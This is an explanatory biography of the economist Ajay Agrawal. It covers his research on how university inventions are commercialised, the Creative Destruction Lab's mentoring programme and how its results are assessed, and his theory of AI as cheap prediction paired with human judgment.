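# Ajay Agrawal: innovation economist, founder of the Creative Destruction Lab and economist of AI

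## Training and early research on how inventions travel

Ajay Agrawal is a Canadian economist who studies how scientific inventions reach the market and, more recently, how artificial intelligence affects the economy. He holds a chair at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. He founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for science-based start-ups, in 2012 and co-wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018), a bestselling book on the economics of AI. RePEc, an online index of economics papers, lists his work in *Publications by alumni of University of British Columbia*. His entries there up to 2015 are almost all about innovation, labour and place, and AI dominates only from 2018.

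Agrawal's earlier speciality prepared him well for studying AI, because much of the economic debate about AI concerns what happens when some kind of intellectual work becomes cheap, and who benefits. He had already studied a smaller change of that sort, the arrival of email in universities, in a paper with Avi Goldfarb. Goldfarb later became one of his two regular co-authors on AI.

### Education and posts

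Agrawal earned his bachelor's degree in applied science, his MBA and his doctorate in strategy and business economics at the University of British Columbia (UBC), according to *Ajay Agrawal*, his director biography from the services company Genpact. He was only a visiting scholar at London Business School, although the garbled list of degrees in Coursalytics' *Ajay Agrawal*, a profile in a directory of business courses, could suggest that he took an MBA there. RePEc's *Ajay K. Agrawal* dates the doctorate to 1997, but UBC's own record of the thesis gives May 2000 and should be more reliable.

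He did part of his doctoral research as a visitor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which partly explains why so much of his early evidence comes from there. According to Coursalytics, he was an assistant professor at Queen's University in Ontario from 2001 to 2003 and then at the Rotman School of Management, where he became an associate professor in 2008 and a full professor in 2014. Rotman lists him as the holder of the Geoffrey Taber Chair in Entrepreneurship and Innovation.

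Agrawal is also a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in whose working papers much new economics research first appears. The title is an affiliation that tenured professors hold alongside their university posts, not a junior job. The network has more than 1,800 scholars, about 80% of them research associates, according to the NBER's *Affiliated Scholars*. Directors of the research programmes recommend candidates and the board appoints them (NBER, 2025).

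### The thesis: contact, distance and a spoiled invention

Selling an invention is harder than selling a machine because the buyer cannot fully inspect an idea before paying for it, and much of what makes an early invention work may exist only in the inventor's head. Agrawal's thesis, *Economic issues concerning the mobility of scientific inventions* (2000), addressed this difficulty in three essays: a statistical study, a case study and a mathematical model.

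The statistical essay concerns firms that license inventions from universities. These firms usually pay royalties that rise with sales, so royalties give a rough measure of how well an invention did. Agrawal measured how royalties varied with direct interaction between the university's scientists and the firm's, and with the distance between them. For interaction, he reported an elasticity (the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another) of about 3. A firm with 10% more contact than the average licensee therefore paid about 30% more in royalties. The estimate holds "at the mean", that is, for firms near the average. The evidence does not support extending it to a firm with twice the average contact, for which it would imply royalties eight times as high.

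Distance had no significant effect once Agrawal took contact into account, but it may still matter because it makes conversation harder. If a distant firm does worse because its engineers visit the laboratory less often, a comparison of firms with equal contact will hide that disadvantage. On this reading, a distant firm that keeps talking to the inventor can do as well as a near one.

The royalty result is a correlation, though, and could arise without contact raising royalties. A firm that thinks it has licensed a promising invention will spend more time with the inventor. Well-run firms may be better both at working with scientists and at selling products. Royalties could also lead to more contact. Jensen and Thursby, in *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale*, surveyed US universities and found that most of the technologies they licensed were embryonic and needed the inventor's cooperation.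 An inventor who shares in the royalties has a reason to cooperate, and more reason when the royalties look large. To separate these explanations, one would want a change in contact that was unrelated to the invention's promise, such as one caused by a new air route or an inventor's illness.

In *Engaging the inventor* (2006), Agrawal returned to the question with 124 licence agreements for MIT inventions. He called the missing ingredient "latent knowledge", meaning things the inventor could write down but has not. Firms that engaged the inventor were more likely to commercialise the invention, and did so more successfully, under various statistical controls. A third of the firms did not engage the inventor at all. That may have been an expensive mistake, or they may have licensed inventions that needed no explaining or already lost interest, in which case the choice to engage partly reflects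 how the project was going.

The thesis's second essay follows a single invention in robotics and control systems and gives specific reasons why its commercialisation depended on interaction. One case cannot establish how often those reasons apply, but it does explain how interaction contributed, which the royalty regression does not.

The third essay examines a different obstacle, an established firm that wants to prevent the development of a university invention that could become a competing product. Developing the invention costs money, and a newcomer will invest only if it has exclusive rights, because it needs them to expect to earn the money back. The incumbent therefore eliminates exclusivity, so that anyone may use the invention. The newcomer then stays out because the incumbent could enter the same market. The incumbent doesn't want to develop the product either, since each sale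 would reduce its existing business. As a result, an invention that could have been profitable goes unused.

Agrawal called this the "strategy of the commons" and later published a version with Lorenzo Garlappi. The abstract in *Selected Refereed Publications*, his own list of papers, describes the outcome as a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each side's plan remains its best choice at every stage of the game. A threat therefore counts only if the firm would want to carry it out when the time came. The result depends on how much the new product would cannibalise sales of the old one. It is a theoretical possibility, and the model does not measure how often firms do this. Still, it complicates the common view that universities serve the public best by giving their inventions to everybody.

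### How much of the traffic patents record

Economists who study how knowledge leaves universities usually use patents, because patents are public, dated and plentiful. In *Putting Patents in Context*, published in *Management Science* in 2002, Agrawal and Henderson (2001) checked how representative patents are. They combined qualitative evidence with data on patents, publications and citations for MIT's departments of mechanical and electrical engineering.

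Most of the professors in the sample had never patented anything, and most estimated that patents accounted for less than 10% of the knowledge that left their laboratories. The firms that cited MIT's papers were generally not the ones that cited its patents, so a researcher who looked only at patents would misjudge both how much knowledge left MIT and where it went. The number of patents a professor held did not predict how many papers they wrote, but it correlated with how often those papers were cited, which makes patent counts a fair indicator of impact. The 10% figure is the professors' own estimate, and MIT is not a typical university. Still, if patents are a minor channel in two engineering departments at MIT, they seem unlikely to be a major one at most other universities.

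### Inventors who move away

Agrawal still used patents to investigate a question that is difficult to study in any other way. A knowledge spillover occurs when one inventor's knowledge benefits others who did not pay for it. Earlier research by Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson had found that patents draw a disproportionate share of their citations from the inventor's own area. Agrawal examined whether that local advantage disappears when the inventor moves away.

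Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2003), in *Gone But Not Forgotten*, began with a model in which inventors invest in acquaintances much as they might invest in a bond. Let *k* be the value per period of talking to a colleague in the same city, *k\** the value of talking after one of the two has moved, *m* the chance per period of a move and *r* the interest rate. The relationship is then worth

V = (k + (m/r) k\*) / (m + r).

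A tie worth 10 a year in the same city and 4 a year at a distance, with a 10% yearly chance of separation and an interest rate of 5%, has a total value of 120. If all communication stopped at the move, it would be worth about 67, so nearly half its value comes after the separation. The formula also implies that people who expect to move will invest less in local ties when distance weakens them enough (*k* greater than *k\**), and will favour friendships that hold up better at a distance.

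They took the 55,664 North American patents with a 1990 application date that later patents had cited, and paired every inventor with every citation, which gave 992,362 observations. Almost 60,000 of these, about 6%, concerned "movers", people who had previously patented in a different metropolitan area. They matched each citing patent with a control patent from the same application year and technology class, with the closest grant date, that did not cite the original. The control accounts for the geographic clustering of industries. If medical-device patents come largely from Boston, then citations to medical-device patents will too, whether or not inventors there talk to one another.

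In the 1990 data, 3.4% of the control patents came from the mover's former city. The share was 1.7 percentage points higher among the citing patents, so having lived in a city was associated with a 50% higher chance of a citation from there. The difference for an inventor's current city was about 3.1 points, making the former city's advantage roughly half as large.

Distance could also explain the pattern. People tend to move short distances and deal more with nearby places, so New York inventors may draw citations from Boston simply because it is close. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared each former city with another that was about as far from the inventor's new home and had a similar number of patents. For someone who had moved from Portland to Austin, the comparison city was Seattle. The excess was 1.6 points in the former cities and 0.6 points in the comparison cities. The difference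 of about one point is closer to a 30% increase than to 50%. Agrawal and colleagues regard it as a lower bound, because friendships may themselves fade with distance. The 2006 journal version, *Gone but not forgotten*, kept the figure of about 50% and attributed a large part of the effect to institutional links.

Having once lived in the same city raised the chance of a citation by 63% between technological fields and by 36% within a field. This fits the social explanation, because specialists in the same field meet at conferences and read the same journals wherever they live, while a chemist and an electrical engineer may know each other only because they once lived in the same town. These are proportional increases, however, and citations between fields are probably rarer to begin with.

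How far to trust these findings depends on how well patent citations show that knowledge passed between inventors. Their legal purpose is to distinguish what is new in an invention from what came before. Applicants supply some citations and patent examiners add others, and some examiners repeatedly cite favourite patents because these explain the technology well. The inventor may never have heard of the cited patent. When Jaffe and his co-authors surveyed inventors, they found that citations do indicate communication, with "a fair amount of noise". This noise is probably not the worst problem, because an examiner in Washington has no particular reason to favour the city where an inventor used to live. Careless citations should therefore obscure the pattern more than create it.

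The choice of controls is more worrying. Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean later used stricter criteria to select control patents, and the clustering of citations within countries disappeared. Technology classes are broad, so if an inventor's former city specialises in one part of a class and the inventor still works in that part, citations will flow back even without friendships. Matching cities on distance and total patents does not correct for this specialisation.

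A different design avoids part of the difficulty by following the same piece of work before and after its author moves. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat did this for 9,483 elite life scientists in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space*, and found that a star's departure barely changed how often scientists at the old location cited the star's earlier articles. The results were different for citations involving patents, so the effect of a move seems to depend on whether knowledge is passing between academics, who have journals, or into industry. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) studied moves between countries and hypothesized that when an engineer leaves Siemens in Germany for IBM in Canada, Siemens gains some access to what other Canadian firms know.

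### Cheaper communication and distant money

If contact matters, technology that makes it easier should change who works with whom. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008), in *Restructuring Research*, tested this on Bitnet, a network that carried email and files between universities in the 1980s. They combined records of when each university connected with data on co-authored articles in seven leading engineering journals to track collaboration between universities over time. Collaboration rose with connection to Bitnet, and middle-ranked universities gained the most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones. The effect was strongest when the two universities were in the same area.

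The last finding is surprising because email worked more as a complement to proximity than as a replacement for it. People who could already meet benefited more from being able to write to each other. One weakness of the study is that universities chose when to connect, so those most eager to collaborate may have connected first.

Agrawal, Christian Catalini and Goldfarb (2015) asked a similar question about money, in a paper on crowdfunding, the raising of small sums from many people online. Investors normally back young ventures close to home, where they can monitor them. The three economists used records from Sellaband, a website where musicians raised money from the public to record an album, to track when local and distant backers invested. The average distance between artist and backer was about 3,000 miles, but local backers invested earlier and responded less to how much others had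 already put in. The difference came from friends and family, people who probably knew the artist personally and had other reasons for confidence, while strangers waited to see money accumulate. The website had removed most of the difficulty of investing from a distance, but social ties still mattered, much as they had for the inventors who moved. Fans backing an album may not behave like investors in a laboratory spin-off.

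### Why sales of inventions fail

All of this research relates to the market for ideas, meaning the buying, selling and licensing of inventions rather than the products made with them. In *Deals not done*, Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and Laurina Zhang (2015) studied sales that never happen, which leave no licence agreements for economists to collect. They surveyed people who license technology and divided the process into three stages: finding a partner, opening negotiations and reaching an agreement. They then examined which problems were associated with failure at each stage.

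The possible explanations came from the theory of market design. A market may be too thin, with too few buyers or sellers, or too congested for the parties to work through the possible offers and terms before the chance passes. It may also be unsafe, so that people fear the other side will misuse what they reveal, which is a serious problem when they are selling information. Thin markets were associated with failure only in the first stage. Congestion-related bargaining frictions mattered particularly in the second, and safety only in the last. Universities and firms also tended to lose their deals at different stages. These associations rest on what people recalled about their own negotiations, and someone whose deal collapsed may not know why. Still, the pattern for thin markets makes sense. Having more potential buyers makes it easier to find one to talk to, but other buyers and sellers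 are little help once a single owner and a single interested firm are bargaining over an invention with no close substitute.

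## The Creative Destruction Lab and its market for judgment

An inventor who cannot find a licensee may start a company instead, but scientific training is little help in deciding whether to look for customers, improve the prototype or raise money first. Agrawal founded the Creative Destruction Lab at the Rotman School of Management in 2012 to help founders make such decisions. The name comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's phrase for the way new businesses displace old ones. A forerunner of the Lab was The Next 36, a programme for young Canadian entrepreneurs that began in 2010 and later became part of NEXT Canada. According to his biography at the Lab, Agrawal co-founded NEXT Canada.

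### Why advice is hard to buy

Canada had strong research but a poor record of turning it into successful companies. The Creative Destruction Lab attributes this mainly to "a failure in the market for judgment". Judgment here means an experienced entrepreneur's knowledge of what a company should do first. (Agrawal uses the word differently in his later work on AI.) Founders with strong science often lack this knowledge, and the people who have it have nowhere to sell it. Investors are the one exception that Sariri, Gatov and colleagues name in *Database, Methodological Tools, and Research Opportunities* (2024), a draft paper about the Lab's records, because they give advice along with their money. But this is little use to founders who need the advice before their companies are worth investing in.

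Geography makes the shortage worse. Joshua Gans, a Rotman economist and Agrawal's other regular co-author on AI, points out in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Better Way to Bring Science to Market* that universities around the world produce science, but the people who commercialise it gather in a few places such as Silicon Valley. A founder elsewhere will struggle to find one qualified adviser, let alone several who disagree usefully. Paying for advice is also risky because a novice cannot easily tell good advice from bad before acting on it, and buying an invention is risky for much the same reason.

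### What a failed test tells a founder

*Enabling Entrepreneurial Choice* (Agrawal, Gans and Stern, 2020; published in *Management Science* in 2021) explains why outside advice could matter so much. A founder usually has several possible strategies for one idea and doesn't know whether the idea is good or which strategy suits it. Testing a strategy also tests the idea, so if the test fails, the founder cannot tell which was at fault without trying another strategy, and a young company has the resources for only a few such trials.

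A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose a founder thinks her medical device has a 50% chance of being a good idea. She could sell it to hospitals or license it to a manufacturer, and if the idea is good, each route independently has a 50% chance of working. A bad idea always fails. Each route therefore starts with a 25% chance of success. She tries hospitals and fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the idea is good falls to

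(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3,

and the chance that licensing will work falls from 25% to about 17%. She might reasonably give up. Now suppose a mentor who knows the hospital market tells her that even good devices succeed there only one time in ten. The same failure then lowers her confidence in the idea only from 50% to 47%, so licensing is still worth trying. Had she met the mentor earlier, she would have tried licensing first.

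Agrawal and his co-authors conclude that founders choose better when testing is cheaper, when someone can tell them which tests will separate the two explanations, and when they run them in a sensible order. They hypothesise that institutions that make it easier to pass on and combine judgment will help start-ups succeed. The Lab is one such institution, but it had been running for eight years when the paper appeared. The theory gives a reason for the Lab's design but is not evidence that the design works.

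### A start-up's year at the Lab

A typical applicant has or is building a prototype and plans to raise between US$500,000 and US$5 million within a year, according to the Creative Destruction Lab's guidance for applicants. Interviews take place in August, and a committee at each site decides in early September. Up to the 2023/24 year, the Lab had admitted 3,565 of roughly 14,500 applicants, or about one in four. It charges no fee and takes no equity. Donors, corporate partners and governments pay for the programme.

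The year consists mainly of four full-day sessions about eight weeks apart, with a fifth for graduation. Sariri and colleagues describe how a session works. A week beforehand, mentors receive a short dossier on each venture, covering its finances, progress and the objectives its founders propose for the next eight weeks. In the morning, the founders meet privately with four to six mentors. In the afternoon, all the mentors and founders in the group meet in a classroom, where a professor moderates a debate about what each venture should do. They settle on three measurable objectives for each venture.

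The founders then leave the room and the moderator goes through the ventures one by one, asking which mentors will give four hours of their time to help. If nobody raises a hand, the venture is out of the programme. A venture that misses an objective is not automatically removed, since the objective may have been a mistake. Ventures attend 2.9 sessions on average and receive about 22 hours of help between sessions. According to CDL-Melbourne's *Annual Report 2024/25*, 53% of participants at that site graduated.

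The help can be modest. One founder, Miresmailli, developed a system that uses AI to detect stress in greenhouse plants before growers would notice it. According to UBC, he described the business as a "centre for disease control" for plants and credited a Lab mentor with the analogy. A good analogy makes a technical product easier to explain to customers and investors, though it is hard to say how much this one helped the company.

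Sariri (2025), in *The Economics of Advice*, gives a more systematic account of what mentors contribute. He studied 253 ventures and 192 mentors from the 2018–19 year and compared the 2,271 objectives that founders proposed with the 2,271 that came out of the classroom discussions. The share of objectives devoted to market and product research rose by 50%, and the share for business planning rose by 30%. The share for sales and marketing fell by 25%, and the share for developing and launching technology fell by 30%. Sariri summarises the advice as "do less and learn more", which is close to what the theory recommends, because research and planning cost little and leave the other strategies open.

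Among the mentors, angel investors, who invest their own money, were twice as likely to volunteer when most of a venture's objectives were experiments (22% against 11%). Venture capitalists, who manage other people's money, showed no such preference and were more inclined to help with analysis. All the angels had founded companies, compared with about half of the venture capitalists. Sariri attributes the difference to this experience, arguing that people learn to design business experiments by running a company.

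The Lab does not invest in its ventures, but its mentors and corporate partners may. Giraffe Bio, a biotechnology company in the minerals programme, received seed money from BHP Ventures, a partner of the Lab. Mentors are volunteers, attracted partly by the prospect of finding such investments. In this "market" for judgment, they exchange advice for an early look at companies rather than for money. This gives them more reason to help a venture they might invest in than one that merely needs advice badly.

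### From one classroom to sixteen sites

The first group, in 2012/13, had 24 start-ups. In 2015 the Lab added a programme for AI companies, which also drew Agrawal towards researching AI. Vancouver became the second site in 2016, and Calgary, Montreal and Halifax followed a year later. Paris and Wisconsin joined in 2020, and Seattle, Estonia, Berlin and Melbourne joined later. By August 2026 the Lab was running 26 programmes at 16 sites, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *The Creative Destruction Lab is using data to reveal what makes startups* for The Logic, a Canadian business newsroom. The Lab's website also lists a seventeenth location, Cleveland.

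Public money paid for part of this growth. In October 2018 the federal government announced a grant of C$25 million over five years for a project to build an AI model that would predict which science-based start-ups would succeed. According to Hemmadi, the two sides reduced the award in April 2021 after the Lab revised its budget, and Ottawa contributed about C$17 million to a project that cost C$69 million. Most of the money went on the salaries of staff who ran the programmes and built the dataset. The Lab's aim changed from ranking ventures to understanding why some succeed, which its chief executive, Sonia Sennik, considers more useful at this early stage.

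The newest federal support is for defence. In October 2025 the Creative Destruction Lab (2025) launched a programme for up to 25 ventures a year with "dual-use" technologies, which have both commercial and military customers. The government announced funding for it on 26 February 2026, according to the Creative Destruction Lab (2026). Besides the usual objective-setting, the programme includes workshops on defence procurement, another area in which scientists seldom have judgment.

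### What the C$51 billion measures

The Lab measures its success by "equity value creation", which is based on the valuations of participating companies. It began with a target of C$50 million within five years and passed C$790 million in 2017. Its latest total, which is undated, is more than C$51 billion. That figure had appeared by 2025, when Monash University's *Next-generation innovators put deep tech to the test at Creative Destruction Lab* gave the same number in Australian dollars, which is a different amount. The best-documented total, from Sariri and colleagues, is about US$30 billion as of September 2024.

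Staff survey former participants twice a year, check commercial databases and record what each company was worth when it last raised money. If they do not know how much of the company the founders still own, they assume it was worth four times the sum raised. A company that raises US$5 million would be valued at US$20 million before the new money arrives, as if the investors had bought a fifth of it. Even a known valuation is an estimate for the whole company based on the price that some investors paid for a small stake, often with protections that other shareholders lack.

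Most ventures contribute little or nothing to the US$30 billion total. Only 789 of the 3,565 had raised money after joining, and at an average valuation of US$36.2 million, they account for US$28.6 billion of it. The value is concentrated within that group too. Among the 253 ventures that Sariri studied, the median valuation four years later was zero, and the most valuable company, at C$507 million, accounted for a fifth of the combined value.

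It is also unclear how much of this value is due to the Lab. About 69% of its ventures had taken part in other start-up programmes, which could count the same companies in their own totals, and 48% said they had already raised more than US$500,000. Only 42% were Canadian, although the Lab was founded to improve commercialisation in Canada.

Selection is a more basic problem. The Lab turns away about three-quarters of applicants, its mentors then remove ventures they don't want to help, and some mentors invest in those that remain. A programme that chose promising companies and taught them nothing could also report an impressive total. Measuring what the Lab added would require knowing what its companies would have been worth without it.

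### Whether the mentoring works

Two prominent publications about the Lab do not address this question. One is a 2019 Harvard Business School teaching case that Karim Lakhani co-wrote. According to the Lab's summary, the case is set at the first "Super Session", a gathering at which Agrawal was considering expansion into fields such as space and health. The case documents the method and raises the question of whether it can scale, but does not estimate the method's effect. The other publication, *Database, Methodological Tools, and Research Opportunities* (Sariri, Gatov and colleagues, 2025), is the NBER version of the draft paper. It introduces a dataset on about 15,000 applicants and nearly 2,000 mentors and explains how researchers can use it. Several of its authors work for the Lab, according to their disclosures, and the federal grant paid for most of the research.

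The best evidence of an effect comes from Sariri's study of advice. Mentors prefer to help promising companies, so comparing ventures that received more and less mentoring would be misleading. Sariri used the mentors' diaries to address this problem. Before the first session, the Lab's managers match each venture with mentors whose expertise suits it. Some of those mentors miss later sessions because of other commitments, which presumably have nothing to do with the venture's quality. A venture received about 0.8 more hours of help for each additional matched mentor who attended.

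Using only this accidental variation, he estimated that an extra hour of mentoring raised a venture's chance of above-median funding by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 43%, and its chance of surviving after about four years by 0.8 points, from 87%. If every hour counts equally, one mentor's four-hour commitment adds about six points to the chance of above-median funding, a large gain for so little time. But the median venture in the sample raised nothing, so "above-median" may often mean little more than having raised some money.

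The method assumes that a mentor's attendance affects the venture only through the mentoring. One threat to this assumption is that ventures which leave early have no later sessions for mentors to attend. Sariri repeated the analysis for each session separately, and the results held up. A harder problem is that the mentors are investors. A mentor who attends may invest in the venture or introduce it to someone who will, so part of the apparent effect of advice could come from access to money. Sariri also had ties to the Lab, where he spent seven years as a research fellow, and the federal grant supported his study.

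In a second study, Mohaddeseh Heydari Nejad, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, modelled the interactions of 1,800 of the Lab's start-ups with 1,500 mentors. Her results, reported in *Measuring the impact of mentoring for entrepreneurs* (Baggott, 2024), suggest that mentors improved the companies and also learned which ones were good, partly from one another. Identifying good companies helps direct time and money to them, but it can also raise the valuations of the Lab's graduates without improving the companies themselves.

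Both studies concern ventures that the Lab had already admitted. A test of the whole programme would compare them with similar ventures that it rejected, but none of the ten works on the Lab's research list is designed to make this comparison. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2015) made it for Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator, using a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above a cut-off with those just below it. They found that mentoring services could significantly improve performance, while cash and shared office space had no detectable effect. This makes it more plausible that the Lab's mentoring helps, although Chile's programme is different. Repeating the test in Toronto would be harder, because committees choose ventures after interviews and the Lab's staff track the later funding of participants but not of rejected applicants. Outside researchers can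 apply to use the Lab's data, so they could collect the missing outcomes themselves.

The Lab's own data partly support the doubts about scaling. In early sessions, mentors gave less useful business advice to ventures in fields such as quantum computing, which have hardly any past successes to learn from. "This is deeptech, and no one really knows anything," Avi Goldfarb, the Lab's chief data scientist, told Hemmadi. The Lab now asks mentors in its most technical programmes to save their commercial advice for later sessions. The change is sensible, but it also shows a limit to the original diagnosis. A market for judgment can connect founders with experienced people, but in the newest fields hardly anyone has the relevant experience yet.

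## The turn to AI: cheap prediction, judgment and system-level change

In 2012 one of those new fields was deep learning, which trains computers on large numbers of examples. That year Abe Heifets, a computer scientist from the University of Toronto, joined the Lab's first group of founders. He wanted to use deep learning to discover drugs by predicting which molecules would bind to which proteins. A year later, other founders arrived who wanted to use the same technique to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease in 30-second voice recordings, fraud in financial transactions and crime in security footage. Agrawal recalls in a podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024), that he was surprised one method could do all this.

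Agrawal and Goldfarb spent 2015 on sabbatical at Stanford, then worked with Gans in Toronto to develop their ideas into a joint theory. The Lab started an annual Toronto conference on machine learning and business. At the 2016 conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto pioneer of deep learning, said it was no longer worth training radiologists, and the three economists made radiology one of their main examples.

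Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb set out an early version of the theory in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2017 draft marked "very preliminary". That September the NBER held a conference in Toronto on the economics of AI, and the three edited the papers into a book. They published *Prediction Machines* in 2018. Agrawal has since co-edited more NBER volumes on AI, including one on health care and one on political economy, according to RePEc.

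### What happens when prediction becomes cheap

In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) use "prediction" for any process that uses information one has to produce information one lacks, whether or not it concerns the future. Recognising a dog in a photograph is a prediction in this sense. They argue that the recent advances in AI are all advances in prediction, whereas the AI of the 1960s and 1970s used rules that experts wrote by hand. They take no position on whether human intelligence works the same way.

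Ordinary price theory implies that people will use more prediction as it gets cheaper. They start where they already relied on it, as banks did to detect fraud, and then find ways to turn other problems into prediction. Students of Spanish, for example, learn rules and then exceptions, but a translation system learns from thousands of professionally translated documents and predicts what a new sentence would look like in Spanish.

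Cheaper machine prediction also lowers the value of human prediction, which is a substitute, and raises the value of complements, much as cheaper golf clubs increase the demand for golf balls. The main complements are the data used to train the system, the actions that follow from its predictions, and judgment.

Judgment here means working out how good or bad each result of an action would be. Most economic models of decisions assume that people already know this, but the three economists assume that someone has to spend time and effort working it out. An AI system might estimate a one-in-three chance that a mass in a patient's liver is malignant, but somebody still has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary biopsy against the harm of a missed cancer.

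### How judgment changes a decision

Card payments are another of their examples, and some invented numbers show how the theory works. Suppose a bank earns $2 when it accepts a genuine payment, loses $100 when it accepts a fraudulent one and loses $5 in goodwill when it refuses a genuine one. Refusing a fraud costs nothing. If *p* is the chance of fraud, the bank should accept the payment when

2(1 − p) − 100p > −5(1 − p),

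which holds when *p* is below 7/107, or about 6.5%. Now suppose the bank thinks harder about the customers it turns away and concludes that a wrongful refusal costs $20, because many of them leave. The threshold rises to 22/122, or about 18%. A payment with a 10% risk of fraud, which the bank would have refused before, now goes through. The prediction is the same, and only the judgment has changed.

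Prediction and judgment can also make each other more valuable. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. The standard treatment is worth 10 for both. A new treatment is worth either 20 or 0 for each condition, independently and with equal probability, and a doctor needs judgment to work out which. A perfect diagnosis alone gains nothing, because the new treatment is still worth 10 on average. If the doctor works out the values but has no diagnosis, the average result rises to 12.5, because switching helps only when the new treatment is better for both conditions. With both, the average is 15, so the diagnosis adds 2.5 when the doctor also has judgment, compared with nothing on its own.

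In the formal model, this relationship holds only when judgment is neither too difficult nor too easy. If it is so difficult that nobody attempts it, better prediction may not help. If it is very easy, people would otherwise think through every possibility, so a prediction spares them some of that thinking and becomes a substitute for judgment.

The model also allows for automation. If someone can specify in advance what to do in each situation, a machine that predicts the situation can act without a person. The three economists explain self-driving cars this way. They speculate that machines could handle the most common situations, where people know the right action, and the rarest, where nobody can improve on a default, while humans would keep the cases in between. By contrast, economists more often expect people to keep the most complex work.

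### When one decision depends on another

All of this concerns one decision at a time. Goldfarb recalls in a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, that the Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan told him he hated a paper the three had written in 2019, because important technologies do not change the economy task by task. His criticism led the three to work on system-level change, the redesign of a whole set of linked decisions around AI.

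In *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) model an organisation that makes two decisions, using the example of a retailer choosing what to recommend and what to stock. Without AI, the retailer recommends its most popular product to everyone, so the stock manager always knows what to stock. AI tailors the recommendation to each customer. This improves the recommendations, but the stock manager can no longer guess what customers will want.

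The damage depends on how "modular" the business is, meaning how much it still gains from each decision if the other goes wrong. Bresnahan considers Amazon's online store modular because a customer may well buy an imperfect match if it is in stock and convenient. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes and posts them to its customers, is less modular. If a customer dislikes the clothes and returns them, the company gains nothing from having had them in stock.

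An example with invented numbers illustrates the model. Suppose the most popular product suits 60% of customers. In a business like Stitch Fix, a suitable product that is in stock earns $10 and anything else earns nothing. Before AI, the business earns an average of $6 per customer. Perfect predictions alone don't raise this, because the other 40% of customers are now recommended suitable products that the business doesn't have. If the stock manager also sees the predictions, the average rises to $10. In a fully modular business, a good recommendation earns $4 and matching stock separately earns $3. The average there rises from $5.40 to $5.80 with AI alone, and to $7 if the stock manager also sees the predictions. The modular business benefits sooner, but a business like Stitch Fix has more to gain from reorganising.

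*Power and Prediction* (2022), the trio's second book on AI, develops the distinction between this kind of redesign and a "point solution", which inserts AI into an existing process. Agrawal illustrates it with taxis. Drivers could use one AI system to find the fastest route and another to find their next passenger. They would become more efficient, but the taxi business would stay the same. Uber used such predictions in a new system that let people with no professional knowledge of a city drive passengers around it. In 2024 Agrawal told the Technology Policy Institute that the vast majority of companies he saw were still working on point solutions.

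Uber also depended on smartphones, and in many cities it avoided the licensing rules that applied to taxis, so cheap prediction explains only part of its success. The broader theory is also hard to test while firms are still reorganising. Small gains from AI are consistent with large ones following later, but equally consistent with AI being less useful than people hoped. A better test would be whether modular firms adopt AI earlier, and whether firms with closely linked decisions gain more once their departments share predictions.

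### Searching for inventions

Agrawal's early research was about how inventions spread. He later used the idea of cheap prediction to study how people make inventions, with John McHale and Alexander Oettl, his collaborators on earlier research into the movement of inventors. Their *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2018) treats discovery as a search for useful combinations of existing knowledge. A scientist who knows a thousand facts could combine them three at a time in about 166 million ways. Agrawal argues that apparent creative genius is often a good choice of which combination to try, and that AI can make this choice by ranking the possibilities.

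A later model, from 2023, concerns the order in which scientists test the candidates. Suppose one candidate material in 10,000 works and a laboratory can afford 100 tests. Testing at random gives it about a 1% chance of success. If an AI system can pick out 100 candidates that each have a 1-in-200 chance of working, the laboratory's chance rises to about 39%. If the laboratory could afford only one test, the same system would raise its chance from 0.01% to 0.5%. Good predictions are therefore worth much more to a laboratory that can test many candidates.

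Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into stages and expect AI to help more with designing things than with finding good questions. It should also help more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, where the anomalies that might prompt a new theory are scarce. They expect the gains to grow with the share of scientists who are expert in using AI.

The best outside evidence concerns AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Scientists still determined structures by experiment at almost the same rate, apparently using the predictions to help. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early-stage drug developers had turned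 to the newly predicted proteins. These findings roughly fit the search theory, since prediction changed where scientists looked but did not remove the slower work that follows.

The claims about human judgment are less secure. In a September 2025 draft, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) called such judgment "likely to remain integral" to science. By March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues were assuming, but had not shown, that it was "indispensable" for some tasks, such as weighing trade-offs and inferring the best explanation from limited evidence. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. People chose those problems, but finding a proof also involves deciding which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI can evidently do much of that.

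### Whether AI still only predicts

*Prediction Machines* appeared more than four years before ChatGPT. Agrawal argues that language models are still predicting even when they write essays or build software, because they produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Goldfarb likewise says that these systems are still computational statistics "under the hood".

Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that he did not foresee how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems, and that driverless vehicles took longer than the three had expected. He also thinks they emphasised the wrong part of their book. It advised managers to identify the prediction problems in their organisations, which is no longer how people think about using AI. In his view, the more important idea was that people find unexpected uses for a technology once it becomes cheap, as when cheap arithmetic led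 to digital music.

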